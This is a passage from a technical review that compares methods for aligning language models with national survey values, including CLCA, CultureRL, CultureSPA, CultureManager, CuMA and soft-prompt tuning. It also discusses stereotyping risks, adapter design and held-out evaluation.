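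1. GPT-4 adapts social situations to China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom. A London bar might become a teahouse in Suzhou. Each of the two characters has a name, an age, an occupation and a private goal.
2. Llama-3.1-70B plays both characters. Its prompt describes the country in a few phrases, such as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective" for China.
3. GPT-4 rates the conversations, and the researchers discard those that it confidently calls bad. This left 509, from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom.
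4. A model writes down the intention behind each turn and, where it sees a reason to, explains it by the culture.
5. A smaller model trains on the conversations, from both characters' sides, and on the intentions.

In one Chinese conversation, a 45-year-old tourist in a shopping mall asks a 35-year-old security guard where the restroom is. The guard gives directions and then offers to escort him there. The label attributes this offer to respect for an older person, "as is customary in Chinese culture", although the tourist is only ten years older than the guard.

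Liu and colleagues tested seven models on 44 WVS questions about social values, using persona prompts based on 1,000 real respondents per country. They measured the gap between the model's and the respondents' answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P;Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

| Model | Before | After CLCA |
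|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.511 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.482 | 0.488 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.608 | 0.603 |

Six models improved, Llama-3.1-8B by far the most. It also matched individual respondents' answers in 39.7% of cases, up from 31.6%. But the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the survey than any trained model, including its own trained version, so the choice of model mattered more than the training.

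The study has better controls than most of this literature. When the researchers replaced the conversations with multi-turn mathematics tutoring, Llama-3.1-8B improved to 0.582, about a fifth of the full gain. Conversations based on Wikipedia pages about each culture left it at 0.601, and role-played chats about topics such as local dishes and festivals made it slightly worse (0.613). So neither practice at conversation nor cultural facts explain most of the improvement. Fewer refusals could also explain it, because Liu and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, and a model that has practised speaking as a person may refuse less often. They also didn't train on social conversations without any cultural adaptation, or on conversations adapted to another country.

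CLCA's training data contains some survey information but no individual survey answers. The phrases that describe each country carry this information, because they come from Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to the WVS.

### A reward for agreeing with the majority

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead of example answers. The model writes several replies to a question, a second model grades them, and training makes replies like those with higher grades more likely. The grades depend on real survey answers.

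1. The researchers pick WVS questions on which countries' most common answers differ, and GPT-4o keeps those that concern values. This leaves 62.
2. They turn each country's most common answer into a statement. One of Turkey's is that "work should always come first, even if it means less spare time".
3. A program sorts the questions into eight groups by topic, such as religion, gender roles and work.
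4. For each training question, the program finds the closest group and passes the country's statements from that group to GPT-4o-mini, which grades the replies. A reply gets +1 if it supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

The training uses 500 questions from *CultureLLM*'s collection, without the answers, for each of nine countries: Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. The model being trained is Qwen2.5-3B. For example, if the question is whether work matters more than leisure, a reply for Turkey that puts work first gets +1.

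Training then compares each reply's reward $r_i$ with those of the other replies to the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes a reply with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and one with a negative value less likely, while limiting how fast the model changes. Suppose four replies earn 1, 1, 0 and −1. Their values are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The evasive reply, which earned a neutral 0, has a negative value, so the model learns to take the majority's side whenever some of its other replies do.

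Zhao and colleagues report WVS results as 1 − JSD, on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over the nine countries, the untrained model scored 72.5, a single model fine-tuned on CultureLLM's answers scored 79.5, and a single CultureRL model scored 82.8, so ordinary fine-tuning achieves about two thirds of CultureRL's gain. The results table doesn't include a uniform guess as a baseline. On the Andorran question about politics, a uniform guess would have scored 98.9. The test also comes from the same survey as the 62 statements, so part of the gain may be on questions whose majority answers were already in the reward.

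GPT-4o-mini's grades are fairly reliable, at least for China. They matched human labels on 81% of 101 replies that the researchers checked against Chinese statements. The researchers also had GPT-4o compare open-ended answers from CultureRL and from ordinary fine-tuning, and it chose CultureRL's for most countries. But they gave GPT-4o the same country statements to judge by, so this result mostly confirms that the CultureRL model learned what it was rewarded for.

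### Where real survey answers enter

| Method | Training data or reward | Filter or guidance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark | Yes, as the opinion in each pair | Yes | No, mainly content moderation and Hofstede's survey |
| CultureSPA | No | No, except perhaps in the lists of similar cultures | Yes, majority answers |
| CLCA | No | Indirectly, through short descriptions of each country | Yes, respondents' answers |
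| CultureRL | Yes, majority answers in the reward | Yes, to select questions | Yes, national distributions |

### Does this training strengthen stereotypes?

A model's picture of a culture may be a stereotype, and training on that picture could make the stereotype stronger. This objection is most serious for CultureSPA, where the same model writes the questions, answers them and in effect selects the data. Let $V$ be a country's real survey answers, $\theta$ the model's weights before training and $\theta'$ the weights after it. Everything in $\theta'$ comes from $\theta$ and from random choices that have nothing to do with the country. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

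$$I(V;\theta') \le I(V;\theta),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Training of this kind can't teach the model anything new about the country.

In the earlier example, Durmus and colleagues' model almost never rated sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable until Russia was added to the prompt, and then it did so more than twice as often as Russians did. CultureSPA's filter could do harm because it selects for such changes. With that model, it would probably have kept "morally unacceptable" as a Russian training answer.

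CLCA's data also contain signs of stereotyping. The labels attribute a character's intention to culture in 53% of Mexican turns and 45% of Chinese ones, but in only 33% of Japanese, 32% of German and 30% of British ones. Liu and colleagues asked two people from each country whether a sample of these explanations was plausible. The raters accepted 92% of the Japanese explanations but only 61% of the German ones. The samples were small, and raters from the same country sometimes disagreed about the same data. Liu and colleagues warn that the conversations may contain caricatures.

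The usual reply is that models contain more information about a culture than their default answers reflect. The inequality allows this because it limits the information a model contains, not how the model answers. Naming the country raised Llama-3-8B's score from 62.29 to 66.22 without any training, so the model had useful information that its default answers left out. Training could make it use that information more consistently.

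To support this reply, the CultureSPA team tested the filter by comparing equal amounts of three kinds of training data: answers that changed when the prompt named the country, answers that stayed the same, and a random mixture. The unchanged answers improved the match for countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia, but clearly worsened it for Asian and African countries. The random mixture helped across countries, and the changed answers helped most. The team concludes that answers which adapt to a country are more likely to represent it accurately than answers that never change, which are more likely to reflect the model's biases.

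This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because training on mostly false stereotypes should have lowered the scores. But the changed answers may teach the model to move away from Western opinion in general, which would improve the match with many Asian and African countries without teaching it about each one. The model may also exaggerate a country's views, which the score can't detect. If 55% of a country agrees with a statement, a model that always agrees when speaking for that country gets a perfect score.

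A better test would measure how far the model overshoots. For a given answer, let $m_0$ be the model's probability without a country, $m_c$ its probability with the country named, and $p$ the real share of respondents. Then

$$e = \frac{m_c - m_0}{p - m_0}$$

is 1 if the country prompt moves the model by the right amount, above 1 if it moves the model too far, and negative if it moves the model the wrong way. In the Russian example,

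$$e = \frac{73.9 - 0.8}{31 - 0.8} \approx 2.4.$$

Researchers could calculate $e$ before and after training on questions where $p$ and $m_0$ are far enough apart. If training draws out knowledge, $e$ should move towards 1. If it strengthens stereotypes, $e$ should rise further on questions where it was already above 1.

Researchers could also ask outsiders to guess a country's answers, then test the model on the questions where those guesses were badly wrong. The model's answers should move towards the survey results if it has real knowledge of the country, and towards the guesses if it has a stereotype. Swapping the countries' labels in the training data would test for a general shift away from Western opinion. If training on Thai answers labelled as Kenyan improved the match with Kenya as much as training on correctly labelled answers did, the improvement could not be due to knowledge of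 Kenya.

Real survey answers make the training less circular, but they don't rule out stereotyping. CulturePark still has GPT-3.5 invent the reasons, and CultureRL turns a majority's opinion into a rule. In one CultureRL example, someone asks whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The Iraqi model's answer is yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The survey supports that as a description of most Iraqis, but the person asking may well be an exception. Stories written by people from the culture, or their judgments of particular situations, could show when such a rule doesn't apply.

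### How much cultural material do models learn from?

The reply about unexpressed knowledge holds only if the models have that knowledge. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the training data. They used Command A, a language model from Cohere, to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by whether they had cultural content, what kind it was, and which place it was about. Cultural content here covers facts and customs, values and opinions, behaviour in particular situations, stereotypes, and general references such as food or holidays.

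| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Original training on web text | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning on instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences between answers | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Fine-tuning on instructions, written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preferences collected from people in many countries | 50.3% |

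The share falls sharply after the original training, although not at every step. Much of the fall comes from the growing proportion of mathematics, which makes up 89% of the OpenThoughts sample. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback. The high figures for Aya and PRISM show that later training data can contain a lot of cultural material if developers collect it from people in many places.

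The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. They also took equal numbers of documents from most languages, which gives small languages more weight than they have in the full collection. The labels are also noisy. Agreement between Command A and the majority of human annotators on the cultural label ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators also disagreed with one another a good deal.

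These figures show the limits of what self-written data can achieve. Most of the cultural material in every dataset consists of facts and general references, so a model may have learned much more about a country's festivals than about its people's opinions. The material is also geographically uneven. Of the 50 places that appear most often in CulturaX's cultural content, only one is in Africa and one in South America. Methods such as CultureSPA could bring back opinions that were in the original training data and that later training made the model less likely to express, but a model can't recover opinions that barely appeared in that data by writing more text about the country.

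Sahu and colleagues don't know which of these is more common, or how much cultural data is needed for alignment. CultureSPA's results suggest that models have some cultural knowledge to recover even for countries with little coverage. Its four African countries (Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe) gained an average of 2.8 points from the data that compared cultures, while the average gain across all 18 countries was 1.8. The four countries still averaged only 64.4 after training, below the overall average of 68.0.

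*The Culture Funnel* also tests two remedies on versions of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. The first was to fine-tune the finished model on the 15% of a translated Dolci dataset that Command A had marked as cultural. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. It fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and by 5 points on mathematics.

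The second remedy was to fine-tune the base model on the whole dataset, with labels for culture, place, subject and task written into the examples. The resulting model scored 8 points higher on NormAd and 1 point lower on BLEnD than one trained on the same data without labels. The labels seem to have helped the model use what the data contained, which fits the idea of unexpressed knowledge. They did not improve its knowledge of everyday facts. Improving that would probably require new data about places missing from the original dataset.

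## Does each culture need its own adapter?

Sahu and colleagues trained a single model on examples labeled with the place each was about. *CultureLLM* trained nine separate models as well as a joint one, and later researchers built systems that switch between adapters. In direct comparisons, separate training does worse than joint training about as often as it does better, even though it should keep one culture's answers from interfering with another's. The choice of training data matters more than whether each culture is trained separately.

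Developers have four main designs to choose from:

| Design | What differs between cultures | What tells the system which culture applies |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all | Only the wording of the prompt | The prompt names the culture |
| One adapter per culture | The whole adapter | A user, an operator or a router picks the adapter |
| Mixture of adapters | How the system combines a shared set of adapters | A router reads the user's profile |
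| Trained prompt vectors | A few vectors placed before the text | A user or an operator picks the vectors |

Cao and colleagues use the first design and name the country in each question. CultureLLM-One, the joint version of CultureLLM, starts its prompts with a line such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well".

### How cultures interfere with each other

CultureLLM's American and Arabic answers about men as political leaders contradict each other ("Disagree" and "Strongly agree"). If a model trains on both answers equally often, with no culture in the prompt, its loss is lowest when it gives each answer a probability of 50%, which suits neither group.

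Naming the culture removes this limit, because the model now sees two different prompts and can learn a different answer to each. But both prompts still pass through the same weights. Let $g_A$ and $g_E$ be the gradients of the loss on the Arabic and the American example, meaning the directions in which a change of weights would increase each loss fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ on an equal mix of the two changes the Arabic loss by about

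$$\Delta L_A \approx -\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\lVert g_A\rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_E\right).$$

If both examples require similar changes, $g_A \cdot g_E$ is positive and the American example helps the model learn the Arabic one. If they require opposing changes, the product is negative and the American example undoes some of the progress on the Arabic one, which is called interference. Separate adapters remove this term, so they prevent interference but also stop the American example from helping.

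Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, argue that interference pushes a shared model towards a bland average, which they call mean collapse. Their proof represents the values of two groups as normal distributions with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, then fits a single normal distribution to both. If the groups make up shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of the data, the best fit has its centre at

$$\mu^* = \pi_1\mu_1 + \pi_2\mu_2.$$

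If two groups of equal size have centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart, views at the average of the two centres are about $2e^{-\delta^2/8}$ times as common as views at either centre. With $\delta = 6$ this ratio is 0.022, so hardly anyone holds the average view.

The proof depends on assuming that the model's distribution over answers has a single peak. A language model gives each answer option its own probability, so it can put all the probability on "Disagree" and "Strongly agree" and none on "Agree". It can also use the user's country if the prompt states it. The proof therefore applies to a model that can't distinguish the groups. Only experiments can show how much a model averages the groups' answers when it can distinguish them.

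### Joint and separate training compared

With GPT-3.5, *CultureLLM*'s separate models for each culture beat the original model by 8.1% on content moderation, and CultureLLM-One, a single model trained on all the cultures, beat it by a little over 4%. With Llama-2-70b-chat, separate training raised average macro F1 by 0.018 and joint training raised it by 0.009. The separate models did better in all nine cultures, but their lead ranged from 0.019 for Bengali to almost nothing for English.

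*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* reports the opposite for CultureSPA, which trains Llama-3-8B on its own answers. The table shows the model's average match with the majority answers of 18 countries. Before training, the average was 66.22.

| Share of the training data | Separate adapters | One joint adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.19 | 65.52 |
| 40% | 65.75 | 66.47 |
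| 60% | 66.23 | 66.56 |
| 80% | 66.44 | 66.63 |
| 100% | 66.75 | 67.29 |

Joint training did slightly better than separate adapters at every data size except the smallest. With all the data, each separate adapter trained on about 3,450 examples on average, while the joint one trained on 62,127. The CultureSPA paper suggests that examples from many countries help the model learn how cultures relate to one another.

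The two methods may have produced different results because their training answers come from different sources. CultureSPA trains on answers the model already gives when the prompt names the country, so joint training mostly reinforces the same behavior for all 18 countries. CultureLLM's answers come from the survey and can contradict GPT-3.5's own answers, so joint training is more likely to create conflicts. The tests also differ, since one uses social media posts and the other uses survey questions.

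A third comparison is inconclusive. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) used data from Reddit and Yahoo to compare adapters trained on one country with adapters trained on all the countries. A country-specific adapter came closest to people's use of language, but only two of the fine-tuned set-ups beat simple prompts on preferences between topics.

### CultureManager: better data or separate adapters?

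*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* proposes a system called CultureManager, which changes both the training data and the number of adapters. It works like this:

1. GPT-4o sees the name of a culture, the name of a task and some unlabelled examples of the task, and writes web search queries. Some concern the task and others concern the culture in general.
2. A search agent finds web pages through Google, and GPT-4o summarises them.
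3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task, about 1,000 per culture.
4. Each culture gets a LoRA adapter trained on its own examples.
5. When a new text arrives, the untrained model names the culture that fits it best, and the system switches on that culture's adapter. If the model replies "Others", no adapter is used.

For detecting gender bias in Chinese, one query asks how traditional values affect people's views of gender. The resulting example says that rural parents often put their sons' education first and that this "perpetuates gender inequality". The example criticises a bias, so it is not itself a biased post. Nobody checked the examples by hand.

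The main test uses Llama-3.1-8B and ten of CultureLLM's classification tasks, two each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. A second test puts true-or-false questions from CulturalBench, a benchmark of cultural knowledge, to Qwen-2.5-7B for China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. Because the paper trains the survey-based models both ways, averaging its F1 scores over the five cultures allows a fairly direct comparison:

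| Training data | Test | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 WVS questions | Ten tasks | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| 50 WVS questions with CultureLLM's rewording | Ten tasks | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| 50 WVS questions | CulturalBench | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| 50 WVS questions with CultureLLM's rewording | CulturalBench | 53.1 | 54.0 |

Joint training has the higher average in three of the four rows. With *CultureLLM*'s reworded data, the joint model now scores higher even on the kind of test *CultureLLM* used, though the joint model's scores varied a lot between runs.

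CultureManager averaged 54.9 on the ten tasks, compared with 40.3 for the untrained model. Separate adapters trained on a similar number of examples from the reworded survey data averaged 47.9, so changing the data added 7.0 points. Separating the cultures raised the average by 3.6 points with one set of survey data and lowered it by 2.2 with the other. On CulturalBench, the new data added 6.9 points.

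The paper also reports results for one model trained on all of CultureManager's data. Scores fell by more than they did with the survey data, but the paper shows this only in a chart. Each culture has its own tasks, such as hate speech for Arabic and spam for Chinese, so the joint model had to learn different tasks as well as different cultures. According to the paper, the variety of task formats made interference worse. Testing the same task in all five cultures would show how much of the drop comes from mixing cultures.

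Part of CultureManager's lead also comes from the two spam tasks. It is 4.8 points ahead of the joint model trained on reworded survey data over all ten tasks, but only 2.0 points ahead without those two. A longer prompt based on ideas from anthropology, with no training, averaged 48.7. With Llama-3.3-70B, that prompt came within half a point of CultureManager on the Arabic tasks (67.2 against 67.6). On the Bengali tasks, however, CultureManager scored 50.7, against 33.0 for the untrained model and 18.2 for the prompt.

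### CuMA: a mixture of adapters

Sun and colleagues' system, CuMA, has eight LoRA adapters and does not assign any of them to a culture. A router learns which ones to use for each person and text:

1. The system writes the user's profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A small frozen model turns the sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, $e_d$.
2. In each layer, the router joins $e_d$ to the model's internal representation $h$ of the current token and gives every adapter a score, $s = W_r[h \oplus e_d]$, where $\oplus$ joins the two lists. The working version uses a small two-layer network in place of the single matrix $W_r$.
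3. The router keeps the two adapters with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights $g_i$ that add up to one.
4. The layer adds the corrections from these two adapters to the output of its frozen weights:

$$h' = W_0h + \sum_i g_iB_iA_ih.$$

A Thai and a Swedish user can therefore get different adapters for the same question, while users with similar values can share them. The training loss is

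$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.01 \cdot N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_iP_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of adapters, $f_i$ is how often the router selects adapter $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives to that adapter. The second term discourages the router from sending everything to the same few adapters. For survey questions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the letter of the respondent's answer.

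For conversations, a second stage of training uses people's preferences between replies. One version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a reply $y_w$ that a user preferred and a reply $y_l$ that the same user rejected. Let $c(y)$ be how much the log-probability of reply $y$, given the user's profile, has changed since the start of this stage. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]\big),$$

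where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model learns to prefer $y_w$ for people with that profile. The other version, GRPO, compares the rewards of eight replies with one another, as CultureRL does, but takes the rewards from GPT-4o.

Sun and colleagues used 500,000 WVS answers from 65 countries to train and test CuMA, with ten answers for training for every one for testing. The table shows the share of answers each method predicted correctly and the Wasserstein distance between its answer distributions and the human ones.

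| Method | Weights trained | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: distance | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 32.4% | 0.397 | 31.7% | 0.385 |
| Untrained, persona prompt | 0% | 37.1% | 0.311 | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.254 | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.3% | 0.221 | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 46.5% | 0.235 | 45.4% | 0.279 |
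| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.9% | 0.190 | 49.0% | 0.198 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.187 | 50.6% | 0.188 |

HydraLoRA also mixes several adapters, but its router uses only the text. CuMA at rank 8 beats it with fewer trained weights, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

The single LoRA adapter is a weak baseline. On Llama it predicted fewer answers correctly than the untrained model with a persona prompt, despite training on hundreds of thousands of survey answers. It may have learned too slowly. Sun and colleagues give a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama, while *CultureLLM* used $2 \times 10^{-4}$, forty times that, for its LoRA training. Full fine-tuning is a fairer baseline, and CuMA beats it by about five points on both models.

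The ablations on Qwen3-8B give a better idea of what the routing adds:

| Version | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |
| Router can't see the profile | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| Router can't see the profile, no balancing term | 45.3% | 0.266 |
| Profile goes to the router but not into the prompt | 44.3% | 0.306 |
| No routing and no profile | 32.2% | 0.352 |

CuMA's survey prompt already states the user's profile in words. Giving the profile to the router as well raises accuracy by 3.6 points and barely changes the distance. Removing it from the prompt lowers accuracy by 6.4 points and increases the distance by 0.118, so the profile helps more in the prompt than in the router. (Sun and colleagues call the version without the profile in the prompt "without semantic routing", although they describe a change to the prompt.)

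Limiting the router to two adapters also helps. When it blended all eight, accuracy fell to 48.1% and the distance rose to 0.227. This fits the idea that keeping adapters apart reduces interference.

Sun and colleagues' other evidence for mean collapse is less convincing. The shared models spread their probability more widely over the options than CuMA does, with an entropy of about 1.38 compared with 1.17. But people also disagree, and the Andorran answers about interest in politics have an entropy of 1.36 in natural logarithms. A map of the router's choices also groups countries into familiar clusters such as Confucian and African-Islamic, but much of this grouping could come from the frozen model that encodes the profiles, which already places descriptions of similar countries close together.

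CuMA was 48.1% accurate on profiles missing from its training data, compared with 36.2% for HydraLoRA and 32.4% for the single LoRA adapter. These profiles were new combinations of attributes such as age, sex and education within countries that were in the training data, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate CuMA would be for new cultures.

In conversation tests with Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o preferred CuMA's replies to the untrained model's in 78.2% of cases on one dataset and 76.8% on another. GPT-4o had also provided the rewards used to train this version. The DPO version, which learned from real users' choices, did almost as well (77.5% and 74.5%), so using GPT-4o for both training and judging probably explains little of the gain. CuMA is slower than a single LoRA adapter. Its rank-8 version took 125 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 46 for the single adapter,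 and then generated text about a fifth more slowly.

### Soft prompts and a survey score without a gradient

A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors, placed before the text, that don't correspond to any words. Training changes these vectors but not the model. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used ten vectors per country. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 40,960 numbers, fewer than a rank-8 adapter needs for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

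Their target was a country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. The model has to answer the whole survey before anyone can calculate these scores, and a tiny change to the vectors usually changes none of its answers. The score stays flat and then jumps when an answer flips, so it has no useful gradient. Masoud and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a search method that needs only the final score:

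1. The search starts with seven candidate prompts, made from the vectors of ordinary words.
2. The model answers the survey with each candidate in front of the questions. A program converts the answers to numbers from 1 to 5 and counts unclear ones as 3.
3. Hofstede's formulas turn the answers into six scores $d_k$. The loss is the average distance from the country's published scores $d_k^*$:

$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}|d_k - d_k^*|.$$

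4. The search moves each candidate $V_i$ towards the best one and adds the difference between two others:

$$V_i' = V_i + \beta(V_{\text{best}} - V_i) + \beta(V_a - V_b).$$

5. It mixes the new candidates with the old ones, favours those with a lower loss, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds.

Scoring the survey differently would make a gradient available. Hofstede's formulas are weighted sums of average answers, so each written answer could be replaced with the average of the options, weighted by the model's probabilities. The loss would then change smoothly with the vectors, and ordinary training could adjust them, probably much faster. Seven candidates are also very few for a search over 40,960 numbers, and Masoud and colleagues describe their method as refining the starting vectors, with no guarantee of finding the best ones.

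The experiments covered four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each tested on Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. The soft prompts reduced the error on Hofstede's survey in 15 of 16 cases, for example from 21.9 to 2.9 points for the United States with Llama-3.1-8B. However, the search had optimized the prompts for this score on the same questions. On value scores from the World Values Survey, which the search never used, a prompt with handwritten cultural examples had a lower error than the soft prompts in 9 of the 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

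A model can also match the survey well and still give poor answers to open-ended questions. Masoud and colleagues tried 15 settings of the search for China. A panel of GPT models compared each setting's open-ended replies with the untrained model's, and gave the setting with the lowest survey error (12.5) only 10 out of 100. Most other settings scored between 65 and 80.

Training one soft prompt took an average of 24 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so training prompts for fifty countries would take about 1,200 hours. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their adapters in under 15 minutes each. Soft prompts are tiny and easy to swap, but Masoud and colleagues did not compare them with adapters, so their results don't show whether soft prompts could replace adapters.

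### Who gets which adapter?

A separate adapter has less data to learn from, since an adapter for Kenya can't use what another has learned from Nigerian answers. This may be why CultureSPA's separate adapters needed most of their data before they clearly beat the untrained model. Joint training allows this sharing, but it can also make countries' answers too similar, a problem that *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes to survey fine-tuning.

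The user's culture also has to be identified. CultureManager's router identified the right culture for more than 95% of texts in most tasks but did worse on spam. However, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish posts are easy to tell apart by language alone. The router would have much less evidence if a Korean wrote in English or if it had to distinguish a Mexican from an Argentine. CuMA instead uses a profile supplied with the request, which can include age, religion, ethnicity and employment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be wrong, incomplete or unavailable for privacy reasons.

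Cultural boundaries are hard to draw even with full information. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset on values in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They judged whether people belonged to a culture by their nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, time spent there, main language, family background and sense of identity, and concluded that no single attribute was enough. They also found that estimates of a culture's values shifted when the sample covered only some of its subgroups.

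An adapter's label can name a broader culture than its training data cover. CultureLLM's Arabic model was trained on averaged Jordanian and Iraqi answers, so its training gives no evidence that it suits Moroccans. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier system that combined models of different communities for assuming that each model represented its community well, which is hard to test. Each adapter should at least match its own culture better than the other adapters do, but *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on WVS data alone separated cultures poorly.

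Using one adapter per country works worst for people with mixed backgrounds. If a woman grew up in Germany with Turkish parents, the system has to treat her as German, treat her as Turkish, or blend the two adapters, and the blend might not resemble the views of people with her background. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025), which describes a system that chooses among cultural "experts" by user attributes, names such hybrid identities as a difficulty. Masoud and colleagues recommend several prompts per country and a way for users to opt out. With one joint model, she can describe both sides of her background in the prompt or leave them out, although its training data may include few people like her.

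## Does training on some survey questions help with unseen questions, countries and surveys?

A model trained on survey answers is more useful than the survey's published tables only if it also better predicts answers that were not in its training data, such as those from a country the survey missed. Researchers test this by holding back some of the data. Studies differ greatly in what they hold back, and some of these tests are much easier than others.

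### Five kinds of held-out test

| What is new in the test | Example | What the training data can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Other Egyptians answering the same questions | Nearly the whole answer, apart from sampling error |
| Countries | Egyptians, after training without any Egyptian answers | How other countries answered the same question |
| Questions on familiar topics | A new question about trust, after training on several others | How countries answered similar questions |
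| Topics | Questions about politics, after training on family and work | A country's general leanings, at most |
| Surveys | Another organisation's questionnaire | The same as above, but for different wording and answer scales |

Let $m_{qc}$ be country $c$'s average answer to question $q$, and write it as

$$m_{qc} = a_q + d_{qc},$$

where $a_q$ is the average over all countries and $d_{qc}$ is the country's departure from it. A model tested on new respondents has seen both parts. With a new country it has still seen $a_q$, and because many countries are not far from the average, it can do well while knowing nothing about the country. With a new question it has to work out $a_q$ from the wording. It may be able to estimate $d_{qc}$ from the country's answers to similar questions, but a new topic offers fewer of those.

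The order is approximate, because another organisation's survey on familiar topics may be easier than a new topic in the same survey. "Unseen" also means only that the data was not used in fine-tuning. WVS results are public, so a model's original training may have included some of them.

### A loss for whole distributions

The most detailed cross-national tests come from Cao and colleagues, who train on full answer distributions. The model gives each option's letter a score $z_k$, called a logit. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

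$$Q(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the country's real shares $P(k)$:

$$L = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)} = -\sum_k P(k)\log Q(k) - H(P).$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the real answers, which training can't change. Substituting the softmax into the remaining term gives

$$L = -\sum_k P(k)\,z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - H(P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = Q(k) - P(k).$$

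Each training step therefore lowers the score of an option the model overestimates and raises the score of one it underestimates. Suppose a model gives "somewhat interested" 97% on the Andorran question about politics and the other three options 1% each, for a loss of 1.92. The derivative is 0.97 − 0.29 = 0.68 for "somewhat interested" and 0.01 − 0.28 = −0.27 for "not very interested", so probability moves from the first to the second. The loss reaches zero when the model's probabilities equal the Andorran shares. If the target were the most common answer, training would instead push "somewhat interested" towards 100%.

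Cao and colleagues compared four losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over their five test sets, 1 − JSD was 0.823 with the KL loss, 0.778 with cross-entropy, 0.771 with a Jensen-Shannon loss and 0.756 with a Wasserstein loss. The gap between KL and cross-entropy is odd, because cross-entropy against the full distribution differs from the KL loss only by the constant $H(P)$, so the two have the same gradient and should give nearly the same model. The cross-entropy run probably used a different target, such as the modal answer.

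Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used the same KL loss on American surveys and found that a Wasserstein loss gave a similar Wasserstein distance. The choice of training target mattered far more than the choice of loss. On one test set, Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on only the modal answer, and 0.106 after training on the full distribution. Training on 100 answers per question, with each answer repeated in proportion to its share of respondents, worked almost as well (0.107).

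### New respondents

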